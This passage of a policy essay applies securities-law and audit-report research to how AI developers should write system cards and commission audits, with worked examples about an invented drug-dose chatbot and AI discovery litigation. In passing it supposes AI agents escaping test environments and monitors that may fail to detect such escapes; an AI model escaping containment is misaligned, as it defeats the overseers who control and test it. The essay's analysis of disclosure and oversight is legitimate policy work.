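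New rules don't always have this effect. *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting* (Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2014) studied over 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States and found that boilerplate decreased when companies had to adopt international accounting standards. Companies with more boilerplate also tended to have fewer analysts following them and shares that were harder to trade, although companies that few analysts follow may put less effort into their reports.

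AI developers now face a similar temptation, since laws in California and New York require documents from them even if they have little to say under some headings. If a heading does not apply to a model, one sentence explaining why is better than a page of general remarks about the developer's commitment to safety, which a litigant can quote as promises. An SEC official once objected to a warning by Eagle Materials, a building supplier, about the value of its pension assets, because it was unclear why the risk was specific to that company. The writer of a system card can apply the same test by replacing the model's name with a competitor's and rewriting any warning that is still just as true.

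Software can help find these passages by searching for phrases that also appear in other developers' cards or in the previous card. The resulting scores are poor targets, though, because a writer could raise any document's specificity score by adding irrelevant dates.

Companies repeat so much text from one report to the next that a change can be revealing. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared US companies' regular reports with their earlier ones. A portfolio that bought shares in companies with unchanged reports and bet against companies with changed ones would have earned up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, beyond what its risk would explain. Changes in the text also helped predict later earnings, news and bankruptcies.

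Prices did not react when the altered reports came out, so most investors apparently had not compared the versions. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports*, however, found that companies had lower returns around the filing date when they updated their risk factors between annual reports. This may be because the SEC requires these updates only for material changes, so an investor can see at a glance that something has happened. An altered phrase in the middle of a 50,000-word report is much easier to miss.

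A little evidence suggests that the portfolio still works. Sun, of a student trading group at UC San Diego, simulated it from January 2020 to June 2026 and found that it earned a better return for its risk than a fund that tracks the S&P 500. But a comparison with one fund can't establish that the wording was responsible.

An AI developer should expect someone to compare each system card with the last, as Florida's lawyers did with two versions of OpenAI's page about ChatGPT's memory. Publishing a dated list of changes, with the reason for each, lets readers tell which changes reflect worse test results and which only improve the wording. Leaving old text in place just to avoid attention would be a mistake, because a warning can become misleading when the facts change.

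### The safe harbour for forecasts

US securities law gives companies a reason to write good warnings. In 1995 Congress worried that shareholder lawsuits were discouraging companies from publishing forecasts, so it created a legal protection called a safe harbour. Brinker (2012) explains in *Adding Meaning to “Meaningful Cautionary Statements”* that under this rule, investors can't hold a company liable for a false forecast if the company did not know it was false, if the forecast was immaterial, or if "meaningful" cautionary statements came with it.

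Judges have had to decide what makes a warning "meaningful", and *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) describes several of their rulings. A warning must not be cursory or too cryptic for the average investor. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a federal appeals court objected that a medical company's "cautionary language remained fixed even as the risks changed". But a company does not have to foresee the particular problem that makes its forecast wrong.

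Lawyers disagree about whether good warnings protect a company that knows its forecast is false. Horwich argues in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* that they are a complete defence. The SEC has urged courts to consider what the company knew about past events.

The safe harbour would give an AI developer limited protection. It applies to investors' lawsuits against companies that already report to the SEC, so it is no defence to a consumer's claim or to California's case over OpenAI's assurances. The Securities Act (on govinfo, a government website) and the Securities Exchange Act (as copied on CustomsMobile) also exclude forecasts that a company makes in connection with an initial public offering. Forecasts in Anthropic's registration statement, which the nonprofits quote in their complaint, would therefore fall outside the safe harbour.

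Courts have developed a similar defence, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. The law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that private companies can use it too. They generally need adequate warnings and must not have intended to deceive investors.

Even where these defences apply, they cover only statements about the future. They can cover a forecast such as "We expect the next model to resist most attempts at misuse", but not "We monitor every agent during testing", which is a statement about the present. If nobody was monitoring the agents, a list of risks will not protect that statement. A sentence such as "our robust monitoring will keep users safe" combines a claim about the present with a forecast. It is better to split it, find an internal record that supports the claim about monitoring, and give the most likely reasons why the monitoring might fail to keep users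 safe.

### Whether the threat of a lawsuit makes companies vaguer

The safe harbour also gave researchers a way to study how companies respond to legal risk. Before the SEC required risk factors in annual reports, the companies most likely to be sued had the strongest legal reason to write them well. Nelson and Pritchard selected 181 companies with a high risk of shareholder lawsuits and 112 with a low risk, and followed them from 1996 to 2010.

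They measured the length of each risk section, how hard it was to read and how much of it the company had copied from the year before. To measure copying, they split each section into overlapping three-word sequences and calculated:

Resemblance = sequences that appear in both years / distinct sequences that appear in either year

Identical texts score 1. "The model may make mistakes" and "The model may make errors" share two of their four distinct three-word sequences, so they score 0.5. Nelson and Pritchard compared the risk sections of different companies and found an average score of only 0.02.

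Before the SEC made risk sections compulsory, the high-risk companies wrote longer ones, copied less and used plainer language. Their median section grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010, while the median for low-risk companies never exceeded 600 words before the requirement. Both groups copied a great deal, with median copying scores of about 0.61 for the high-risk companies and 0.77 for the low-risk ones. While the section was voluntary, the length of high-risk companies' warnings was also a better predictor of their shares' later volatility. The two groups became more alike after 2005, mostly because the low-risk companies caught up.

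These results suggest that fear of lawsuits doesn't always make companies write less. But in return for their warnings, the companies got protection for their forecasts. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, argue that compulsory risk factors can provide the same protection. According to a summary by HKUST (2022), the Hong Kong university where two of them work, companies that had not published risk factors before 2005 made more forecasts once risk factors became compulsory.

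Legal risk can also make companies disclose less. Nelson and Pritchard cite research showing that companies cut back on disclosure just after being sued, and that US companies issue fewer forecasts than Canadian ones, which face fewer lawsuits. A developer gets no comparable protection for candour in a system card, so it may well behave more like a company that has just been sued.

Vague disclosures can also lead to lawsuits. Hope and colleagues mention that investors sued the furniture retailer Wayfair in 2015 because its risk factors did not name Overstock, a competitor. Campbell and colleagues describe a suit over Credit Suisse's exposure to mortgage-backed securities. The plaintiffs relied heavily on an SEC letter criticising the bank's annual report, including its risk section, and Credit Suisse settled for $70 million in 2011. The settlement doesn't establish that the warnings were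 inadequate, but the case shows that plaintiffs can use a regulator's criticism of a company's disclosures against it.

Nelson and Pritchard also found that companies added to their warnings when their legal risk rose but did not cut them when it fell. If AI developers do the same, their system cards will eventually contain warnings about faults they fixed several models ago, and users will have trouble finding the current warnings. Writers should review old warnings at each release and either remove them or state which versions they apply to.

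### Risks that have already happened

A specific warning can still mislead people if it describes something that has already happened as a future risk. In March 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would probably attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors described privacy failures as something that could happen. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the fault in October, Alphabet's share price fell and shareholders sued.

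In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the main claims go ahead. It reasoned that a warning about what could happen may mislead investors if the company knows it has already happened. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case.

The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook's 2016 annual report warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data and that this could damage its business. Shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused the data. Facebook replied that its business had not yet suffered when it published the report, so the damage was still hypothetical. The court allowed the claim anyway, because a reader could have concluded that the misuse was hypothetical too. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's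 appeal, but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

Both rulings concerned whether the shareholders had alleged enough for their cases to continue, so neither established that the company had misled anyone. Courts elsewhere may also disagree. In a 2015 case against Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, the Sixth Circuit treated risk factors as warnings about the future from which investors should not infer anything about the present. But several of the largest AI developers are based in California, where federal courts follow the Ninth Circuit in securities cases.

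These developers should search each draft for "may", "might" and "could", and compare every result with their incident records. If agents have already escaped from a test environment, "agents could escape" should become something like "agents escaped four times between March and June". The Facebook case suggests making this change as soon as the event occurs, before any harm is known. Alphabet got into trouble by referring back to an old warning, so developers should also repeat the search whenever they republish a page or state that nothing has changed.

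### Silence and half-truths

Some companies try to avoid these problems by not mentioning a subject. The Supreme Court considered this approach in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). One of Macquarie's businesses stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and an international rule was about to restrict the oil's use in shipping. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its filings. When it later announced that demand for storage had fallen, its shares lost about 41% of their value. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC regulations required Macquarie to disclose the problem earlier.

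The Court held unanimously that investors can't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule against misleading statements to investors, even if the company had a duty to disclose the information. They can sue over a half-truth. The Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. Not telling his parents is a pure omission, while telling them that he had dessert is a half-truth.

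AI developers shouldn't take much comfort from this. The SEC can still act when a company omits required information, and investors can sue if a registration statement omits a required material fact. Outside securities law, failure-to-warn claims are often about what a company didn't say. Staying completely silent is also difficult in a system card, which covers dozens of subjects. If the card says that a model passed its safety tests, readers will assume something about the tests that the developer left out.

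A limitation is therefore safest next to the result it limits. The table applies this and the earlier points to the invented chatbot that answers questions about drug doses, with a few more invented details.

| Draft | Problem | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| The model may make mistakes. | It is true of every model. | In March 2026 the model answered 400 of 500 dose questions correctly when they came late in a long conversation. |
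| The model answers 98% of dose questions correctly. | It is a half-truth, because the test used single questions. | The model answered 98% of single questions correctly, but only 80% late in long conversations. We tested it only in English. |
| Accuracy could fall in long conversations. | It already has. | Accuracy fell from 98% to 80% in long conversations. We have not yet fixed this. |
| Our checks will keep users safe. | It mixes a claim about the present with a forecast. | Software compares each dose with a reference list from January 2026. We expect it to catch most errors, but it can't check newer drugs. |

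The revisions give a plaintiff more to quote. "We have not yet fixed this" is an admission that the developer knew about the fault and released the model anyway, and even a user who never saw the card could rely on that admission in court. But the plaintiff could probably have proved the same thing with the internal memo after discovery, and if the developer had published the original draft, it would also have had to explain why it gave only the 98% figure.

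## What outsiders learn from audit reports

A developer that writes its own system card chooses what to leave out, so readers have good reason to want a report from someone who has seen the internal records. A cooperative auditor can write one, but outsiders can't check the auditor's evidence any more than the developer's, and they learn only what the auditor is free and willing to write.

Financial auditing provides the best evidence on how much outsiders learn from audit reports. Since 2013, regulators in dozens of countries have required auditors to write longer reports, and researchers have compared how investors behaved before and after the change. They have also tested whether jurors blame auditors more or less when a report contained a warning. Audits of algorithms are much newer, and in New York City the main difficulty so far has been finding them.

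### From a pass mark to a longer report

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. The opinion can be unqualified (the accounts are fair), qualified (fair apart from a stated problem) or adverse (not fair). An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give one. Most companies on large stock markets receive an unqualified opinion in standard wording, so for decades investors learned little from the report except that the company had passed. In *The art of conversation*, a lecture on audit reports, the accounting researcher Miguel Minutti-Meza compares this to a vehicle emissions test, where some owners would like to know how their car did against other cars as well as whether it passed.

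After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators wanted auditors to explain more. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) was the first to act, and in 2013 it made auditors of large listed companies describe which risks of "material misstatement" had most affected their work. A misstatement is material if it is big enough to matter to investors. Auditors also had to disclose the threshold they used for materiality and explain the scope of the audit. By January 2020, 67 jurisdictions had adopted a similar international standard.

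The United States followed in 2019 with "critical audit matters". Under *AS 3101*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, a matter is critical if it relates to a material part of the accounts and required especially difficult, subjective or complex judgement by the auditor. It must also be something the auditor discussed, or should have discussed, with the directors who oversee the accounts. The auditor must explain why each matter qualified and how the audit dealt with it, and may, but need not, indicate what the tests found.

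Different rules can produce quite different reports on the same company. For 2019, Unilever's auditor listed two critical matters in the US filing, both about taxes. The annual report under international rules listed the same two, plus revenue, investments in subsidiaries and intangible assets. Someone who read only the US filing could have concluded that Unilever's revenue was easy to audit.

The rules also discourage auditors from revealing anything new. The international standard warns them against inappropriately becoming "the provider of original information" about a company, and under the US standard, they are not expected to disclose non-public facts unless explaining a critical matter requires it. As Minutti-Meza points out, the matters come from discussions with directors that usually cover risks already described in the company's own accounts, so an auditor can comply fully without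 telling investors anything they couldn't have read elsewhere. Auditors have little reason to go further, because longer reports have not noticeably raised their fees and a candid one may annoy the client or attract a lawsuit.

An audit report can name the right risks and still tell investors little, as happened with Carillion, a large British construction contractor. In its report for 2016, the auditor KPMG listed three matters: revenue from contracts, revenue from a licensing agreement, and goodwill, which is the extra value a company records when it pays more for a business than its identifiable assets are worth. Carillion revealed severe financial problems in 2017 and collapsed the next year. Critics alleged that KPMG had failed to challenge highly questionable assumptions about contract revenue and goodwill, both of which the report had listed. However, Minutti-Meza doubts that the report's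 wording would have led any investor to question the estimates. Readers also needed to know what KPMG thought of them.

### Whether investors learned anything

The 2013 rule that introduced longer audit reports in the UK covered companies with a premium listing on the London Stock Exchange but not those on AIM, its market for smaller companies, so researchers could compare the two groups. In *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018) followed both groups for two years before the change and two years after it. They measured how far share prices moved and how many shares changed hands in the days around each annual report. They then subtracted the change among AIM companies from the change among premium companies to remove market-wide effects. Each test used about 2,050 to 2,650 annual reports.

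*Research Insights—Consequences of Changing the UK Auditor's Report*, the International Federation of Accountants' summary of an early version of the study, gives the average length of the new audit reports as 2,400 words, up from 757, with four risks in each. But Gutierrez and colleagues found no evidence that investors reacted more strongly to annual reports that contained them. Audit reports that were longer or listed more risks made no detectable difference either. The researchers also found no change in audit quality, which they judged by how much of a company's profit came from unexplained accounting adjustments.

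Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson tried to find out why, using the reports on 488 UK companies. Share prices showed no delayed reaction over the following year, which suggests that investors didn't just need time to digest the new material. The risks that auditors listed were also relevant, since they reflected how uncertain the companies' accounts were. But when the researchers searched earlier annual reports, earnings announcements and conference calls by hand, they found that companies had already disclosed the vast majority of those risks. The study is unlikely to have missed a big effect, because its sample was large enough that it would probably have detected an average price movement of only 0.2% for each additional risk.

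If this explanation is right, longer reports should help most where investors know least. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The consequences of expanded audit reports for small and risky companies*, after the UK extended the rule to AIM companies in 2017, and still found negligible value for investors. This counts against the idea that the reports add little only because readers are already well informed. But the AIM reports were also shorter and listed fewer matters, so auditors wrote least about the companies for which readers had the fewest other sources. In Hong Kong and mainland China, Liao, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2022), in *Consequences of the Adoption of the Expanded Auditor's Report*, concluded that the reports contained little information specific to each company. Three of these studies share an author, Minutti-Meza, so they are less independent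 of one another than the list of countries suggests.

Results from the United States are similar on average. The American Accounting Association's *Unveiling the Impact of the U.S. Critical Audit Matter Disclosure Requirement* summarises a 2023 study by Burke and others, which found that critical audit matters gave the market no additional information overall. But it found limited early evidence that share prices fell when a matter was unexpected. The study also found that companies changed the notes in their accounts that the auditor had referred to.

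This second effect may be more useful. In a survey for the PCAOB's *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022), about a quarter of the partners in charge of audits reported that a client had changed its disclosures because of a critical audit matter, mostly by adding detail or slightly changing the wording. Only 3% of partners auditing the largest companies, and under 1% of those auditing the rest, reported changing the audit itself. So a paragraph in an audit report can improve the company's own disclosures, even if few people read that paragraph.

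Some evidence is more favourable to longer reports. One UK study found that private lenders offered companies easier terms after the change, perhaps because they could judge risks better. Another found that audits improved, but Gutierrez and colleagues could not reproduce several of its results. In laboratory experiments, people respond to auditors' warnings. Christensen, Glover and Wolfe gave 141 business school alumni information about an uncertain estimate, and those who read it in the audit report were more likely to change their investment decision than those who read it in the company's notes. The effect was weaker when the auditor explained how the issue had turned out. But in an eye-tracking experiment, people who saw several warnings paid less attention to everything the auditor hadn't mentioned.

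Of the 53 investors who completed the PCAOB's survey, 21 suggested improvements. They asked for less generic language, and some wanted to know what the auditor thought of the company's assumptions or what the tests had found. The FRC's *Extended auditors reports* found that many British investors were disappointed that auditors rarely explained why the risks or the threshold for a material error had changed since the previous year. They welcomed the few reports that included findings. US auditors, however, have been listing fewer critical matters for the largest companies, with the average falling from 1.69 in the first year to 1.43 in the third.

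An audit of an AI developer might tell readers more than these studies imply, because outsiders have few other sources on things like how the developer monitors its agents during testing. But this is true only if the auditor is allowed to disclose information the developer hasn't made public.

### Whether a warning protects the auditor

Auditors worried that reporting a critical matter would help plaintiffs. If the accounts later turned out to be wrong, a lawyer could show the jury that the auditor had known where the trouble might be. The opposite argument is that the report would help the auditor, because it had warned everyone. Researchers have tested both arguments by giving people a short description of a case in which an auditor missed an error, varying the audit report, and asking how negligent the auditor was.

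Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski (2016), in *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision*, found that warning readers about a critical audit matter increased the blame placed on the auditor. Their 234 student participants read about accounts prepared under either a precise standard or a vague one. Without a critical matter, participants were more lenient toward the auditor when the accounts followed a precise standard, apparently because the rule left the auditor little choice. Adding a critical matter, even one unrelated to the error, removed much of this leniency by suggesting that the auditor had exercised judgement. The increase in blame was smaller under the vague standard, where the auditor already seemed to have more choice.

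Brasel, Doxey and colleagues (2016) found the opposite in a study of 528 people recruited online. Disclosing a critical matter reduced the auditor's liability, but only if the error would otherwise have been hard to foresee. One explanation is that investors seem partly responsible for their losses if they were warned that an estimate was uncertain and bought the shares anyway.

*The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty* (Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to reconcile the results. It distinguishes matters that involve an uncertain measurement, such as the value of a factory, from those that involve a choice of category, such as whether a contract counts as a lease. Among students acting as jurors, the reduction in blame came from the warnings about measurement. This makes sense, because readers who learn that a valuation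 is uncertain know it could be wrong by some amount, but they may expect an auditor who has to choose a category to choose correctly.

Withdrawing a warning can be risky for an auditor. Vinson, Robertson and Cockrell tested this with 336 people eligible for jury service, in an early version of *Juror Perceptions of Auditor Liability after a Critical Audit Matter is Removed*. Participants were more likely to find the auditor negligent if the auditor had dropped a critical audit matter from the report before an error came to light than if the report still included one. When the matter had appeared for several years, participants also thought more about how events could have gone differently, which indirectly increased blame. But regulators intend auditors to reconsider the list of critical matters every year, so auditors can't keep every warning forever.

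The wording around a warning also matters. An audit provides "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Backof, Bowlin and Goodson found, in *The Importance of Clarification of Auditors' Responsibilities Under the New Audit Reporting Standards*, that a related critical matter increased blame when the report left this term unexplained, and that explaining it reduced the increase. The PCAOB left the explanation out of its final standard, while the international standard-setter required it. Explaining what an audit can do is different from disowning it, and the US standard does forbid auditors to use language that minimises their responsibility.

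These experiments don't show what a real jury would decide after weeks of testimony and argument. They also concern accountants, whereas the defendant in most AI cases will be the developer. Still, the experiments give an AI auditor reason to warn about uncertain measurements with a range or sample size, state how much confidence the audit provides, and explain why it drops any earlier concern. The US standard already requires a private version of this last step, in which auditors record whether they treated each material matter discussed with the directors as critical, and why. A plaintiff who wonders about an omission knows that a written explanation should exist.

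### Audits of algorithms

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers covered by its Local Law 144 have had to get an independent audit each year of any automated tool they use for hiring or promotion, publish the results and notify applicants. The audit centres on an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

Impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects / share of the group that it selects most often

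If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio under 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group, and the ratio does not show whether the tool wrongly rejects capable people from one group more often than another. As with COMPAS, a different calculation from the same records could give a very different impression.

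Most outsiders never get to question the ratio because they can't find an audit report. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, or under 5%. Only 13 had posted the notice for applicants. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the legal definition, which leaves employers a lot of discretion. An employer with a bad result could also stop using the tool or reconsider whether the law applied, so the published audits probably overrepresent good results.

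US financial auditing rules avoid this ambiguity by requiring an auditor who finds no critical matters to say so. If the city made every large employer post either an audit or a sentence explaining why it didn't need one, an outsider could tell an exempt employer from one that had ignored the law. If the explanation were false, a litigant or regulator would have a definite statement to challenge.

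The city's own checks didn't reliably make up for the missing information. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective". The Comptroller criticised how the responsible department handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. So an applicant who found no audit on an employer's website couldn't assume that an official had looked into its absence.

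The EU's Digital Services Act requires much fuller reports. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Article 37 requires the auditor to declare any interests, describe what it examined and how, set out the main findings and list the outsiders it consulted. Its opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific changes and a timetable. If it couldn't examine something or reach an opinion, it must explain why.

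The platform then has a month to say how it will respond to the recommendations, and must explain why it rejects any of them. It publishes this response with the audit after removing confidential material, and regulators get the complete versions. An adversarial reader therefore learns of problems that the auditor found and the platform declined to fix as recommended, which is far more useful than a ratio with no commentary.

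The opinions are harder to interpret. The Act requires platforms to reduce risks to society through measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but it sets no numerical threshold for effectiveness. Two auditors could apply different criteria to two platforms and both write "positive", so readers need to check the criteria before comparing the opinions.

### What a useful report states

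An outside reader first needs to know which models and versions the auditor examined, over what dates, and against which promises. If a developer removes safeguards during testing, as California alleges of OpenAI, an audit of only its released models could be accurate and still mislead readers about the company's safety.

The report should also list any records, systems or staff the auditor asked for and didn't get, with the developer's reason. "We found no evidence of escapes" is a weaker statement if the auditor saw only logs selected by the developer than if it searched all of them. For the same reason, the report should separate tests the auditor ran from results it only read, and give the number of cases in each.

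Exceptions are cases where something did not work as promised. Investors have repeatedly asked for this kind of finding, and a useful report says how many exceptions there were, out of what total, and briefly describes them, even when the overall opinion is favourable. The reader also needs to know how many exceptions the auditor would tolerate, which is the question of materiality. In the UK sample that IFAC describes, the average threshold was 0.6% of a company's total assets. *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports* (Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan, 2022) catalogues the percentages that UK auditors use and the figures they apply them to. A reader needs both, because 5% of revenue is usually much more than 5% of profit. Safety has no common unit like money, so an AI auditor has to define a serious failure separately for each promise, preferably before seeing the results.

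Readers will want to know who paid, who chose the auditor and what else it sells to the developer. Clients pay financial auditors too, so payment alone doesn't discredit an audit, but hiding it would give a hostile lawyer an easy question. The auditor should also state what would have changed its opinion. Financial audit reports seldom do this, although it would make them much easier to check against later news. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low and explained that this was mainly because their capabilities were limited, so readers know to reconsider once the models improve.

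All of this can fit into a short passage. Suppose the developer of the invented drug-dose chatbot hires an auditor to check its system card, which now states that software compares each dose with a reference list. The auditor might write:

> We examined version 3 of the chatbot from 1 to 28 April 2026. The developer chose us and paid us $200,000, and we do no other work for it. It refused us access to users' conversations, citing privacy, so we can't estimate how often users receive wrong doses. We asked 500 dose questions late in long conversations, and pharmacists judged 90 of the answers wrong. The card reports 100 errors in a similar test. We also took 200 answers from the developer's test logs and found that the software had not checked 6 of them. We had decided beforehand that more than 2 unchecked answers would be a serious failure. In our opinion, the card describes the chatbot's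 accuracy fairly, but its statement that the software checks each dose is false. With 2 or fewer unchecked answers, we would have asked only for a footnote.

A plaintiff would want to quote the 6 unchecked answers. But if the developer gets the report before it publishes the card, it can repair the software or correct the sentence, and either would leave it better off than unknowingly publishing a false statement. Later readers can also use the figure as a baseline. If a leaked memo puts the true rate at 20%, they can tell that the auditor's sample was unrepresentative or that the software got worse.

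### The new AI audits

Auditors of the largest AI developers will soon have to make these choices. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, and the audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under voluntary commitments signed at the White House in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors sooner, by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

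Reuters also reported a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its rules are followed. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before those standards are due. A contract signed in December should let the auditor widen its work in February, and the first reports should state which version of the standards the auditor used. Otherwise a developer could truthfully advertise an independent audit that had tested it against much easier standards.

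An auditor might confirm that a developer has a monitoring system, and that staff switched it on for every test, without finding out whether it would detect an agent escaping. Readers could easily miss the difference, so the report should state which of these the auditor checked. Similarly, if an audit measures a developer against its own safety framework, the developer can pass by following a weak one. The auditor doesn't have to rewrite the framework, but it can tell readers which important risks the framework doesn't cover.

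The most important choice is whether auditors may reveal facts that the developer has not published. Financial regulators discouraged auditors from doing this, which is probably one reason investors learned so little from longer reports. Copying that restriction would be a mistake for AI, where outsiders have less information. Developers have legitimate secrets, including details that would help an attacker. An auditor could handle these as the Digital Services Act does, by giving regulators the full report and publishing a version without the sensitive parts. Even the public version could usually include the number of exceptions.

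Illinois has until 2028 to settle such details. Because its audits are annual, it should plan for the second report as well as the first. Each report could list the previous year's exceptions and record whether the developer fixed them, whether the auditor tested the fixes, and why any are no longer listed as exceptions.

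## What courts can compel and what opposing experts need

An auditor sees the records a developer agrees to show. People who sue the developer can ask a judge to order more, including records that nobody expected an outsider to read, but court orders take longer and cover less than this suggests. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines lawsuits over AI and older automated systems and finds that access to evidence often determined whether a claim could go ahead.

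### How a record reaches an opponent

Suppose the user who fell ill after following the chatbot's wrong drug dose has sued in a US federal court. The developer's duty to preserve relevant records began when it should have expected a lawsuit, perhaps when the user first complained. Its lawyers should then have issued a litigation hold, which tells staff to stop deleting those records. The hold should cover the version of the model that gave the wrong answer, because the fault might not be reproducible in a newer version. The developer doesn't have to preserve everything it has. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025) recommends identifying which employees have relevant information, which AI tools they used and where the data are. Judges look for reasonable, documented steps and don't expect perfect preservation.

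The user's lawyer next sends written requests for documents, which the developer normally has 30 days to answer. The lawyer can also question staff under oath. Lawyers can't easily request a record they don't know exists, so they search published documents for clues. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's hiring software discriminates. The plaintiffs asked for data from any bias evaluations of the software. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed, although its fact sheet mentioned statistical tests for bias. According to Cen and colleagues, the court accepted this answer without further inquiry. Another judge might investigate, so a company that mentions a test in public should make sure its lawyers know where the results are.

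The developer can object to a request, because federal rules limit discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges consider how much is at stake, what each side can afford, who already has the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Specific numbers also help the developer show that burden. When OpenAI asked *The New York Times* for prompts and outputs from the newspaper's internal AI tool, the judge found them irrelevant, and added that reviewing tens of thousands of entries would have been disproportionate anyway.

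Courts can reject inflated estimates of the work needed to produce records. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect unemployment fraud, and a state audit later found that 93% of more than 22,000 fraud findings involved no fraud. In the lawsuit that followed, the state agency proposed to produce claimants' records by printing them screen by screen and scanning the pages. Lawyers for the contractors who built MiDAS replied that one database query would be enough. The judge wouldn't let the agency treat the most laborious method as the starting point just because it controlled the data. Judges can also order a small sample first, or make the side requesting the records pay part of the cost.

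If the records are confidential, the parties negotiate a protective order or the judge writes one. The developer can usually send copies of documents, but it will often insist that the other side's expert inspect source code on a computer the developer controls. The code alone may not be enough. When teachers in Houston challenged software that scored them on their students' test results, their expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. Each score depended on the results of all the other teachers. An expert in the drug-dose case would similarly need the test questions, the settings and the scoring rules as well as the model.

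The expert then writes a report that states every opinion, the reasons and data behind it, and the expert's qualifications and pay. Mistakes at this stage can keep the testimony out of court. In the Michigan case, the judge barred an algorithms expert from testifying because the plaintiffs had named the expert only as a rebuttal witness and had not provided the full report that the rules require for evidence supporting their own case.

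The penalty for losing electronic records depends on why they were lost. If a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep them and they can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. The judge can impose the harshest penalties only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records. The judge may then tell jurors to assume that the records were unfavourable to that party, which lawyers call an adverse inference, or decide the case against it. In a Michigan case, several contractors' mailboxes had disappeared, some after the litigation hold, and the judge ordered testimony about when and how they were lost.

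### How developers resist, and what experts lack

Cen and colleagues chose their cases from their own knowledge, a casebook, news reports and legal searches. The sample shows what companies argue but not how often each argument works. Three common arguments dispute the need for a record, and three concern the cost or harm of producing it:

- A general description of the method is enough. Houston's school district argued this, and the court disagreed because teachers still couldn't verify their scores.
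- The developer's own tests are enough, so nobody else needs to run any.
- People made the decision and the software only helped. UnitedHealth makes this argument about a model that predicts how much care patients need after leaving hospital. It asked the judge to consider first whether the model had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, before any wider discovery. The judge refused.
- The record is a trade secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores without disclosure of how the program weighed each factor, but required a written warning about its limits.
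- Disclosure would invade other people's privacy. Michigan's agency used this argument to withhold a list of about 44,000 claimants, and lost.
- Production would be too expensive or difficult. In a copyright case against Meta, the judge relied on the company's own technical paper to conclude that a request for raw data was disproportionate.

Together, these arguments can create what Cen and colleagues call a Catch-22, in which claimants can't justify their request without evidence from the records they are requesting. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners allege that automated tools led the insurer to scrutinise Black customers' claims more closely. The court limited the first phase of discovery to identifying the tools. State Farm produced about 14,700 pages, and its lawyers objected when the plaintiffs asked its witnesses how the tools worked. The company then argued that the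 record already showed the case couldn't proceed as a class action. The judge rejected this argument in June 2025 and ordered the second phase, so claimants can sometimes escape the Catch-22.

An organization that never tests its tool for bias or errors can still lose in court. Idaho's health department had never tested the accuracy of a tool that set budgets for disabled people's care, and it lost. The court ordered it to redesign the tool and test it regularly. Some organizations may still be tempted to avoid discovery by not testing, since Workday's success with its "algorithm, not a model" argument seems to reward this, as Cen and colleagues point out.

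Cen and colleagues list seven things that developers usually have and claimants usually lack. The table applies them to the drug-dose case.

| What the developer has | What an opposing expert could do with it |
|---|---|
| The model | Ask the version that gave the wrong dose the same question many times |
| Data | Check whether its training examples contained wrong doses |
| Documentation | Find out who knew about errors in long conversations, and why the developer released the model anyway |
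| Logs of use | Estimate how often real users received wrong doses |
| Expertise | Work out which records to request and which technical explanations to doubt |
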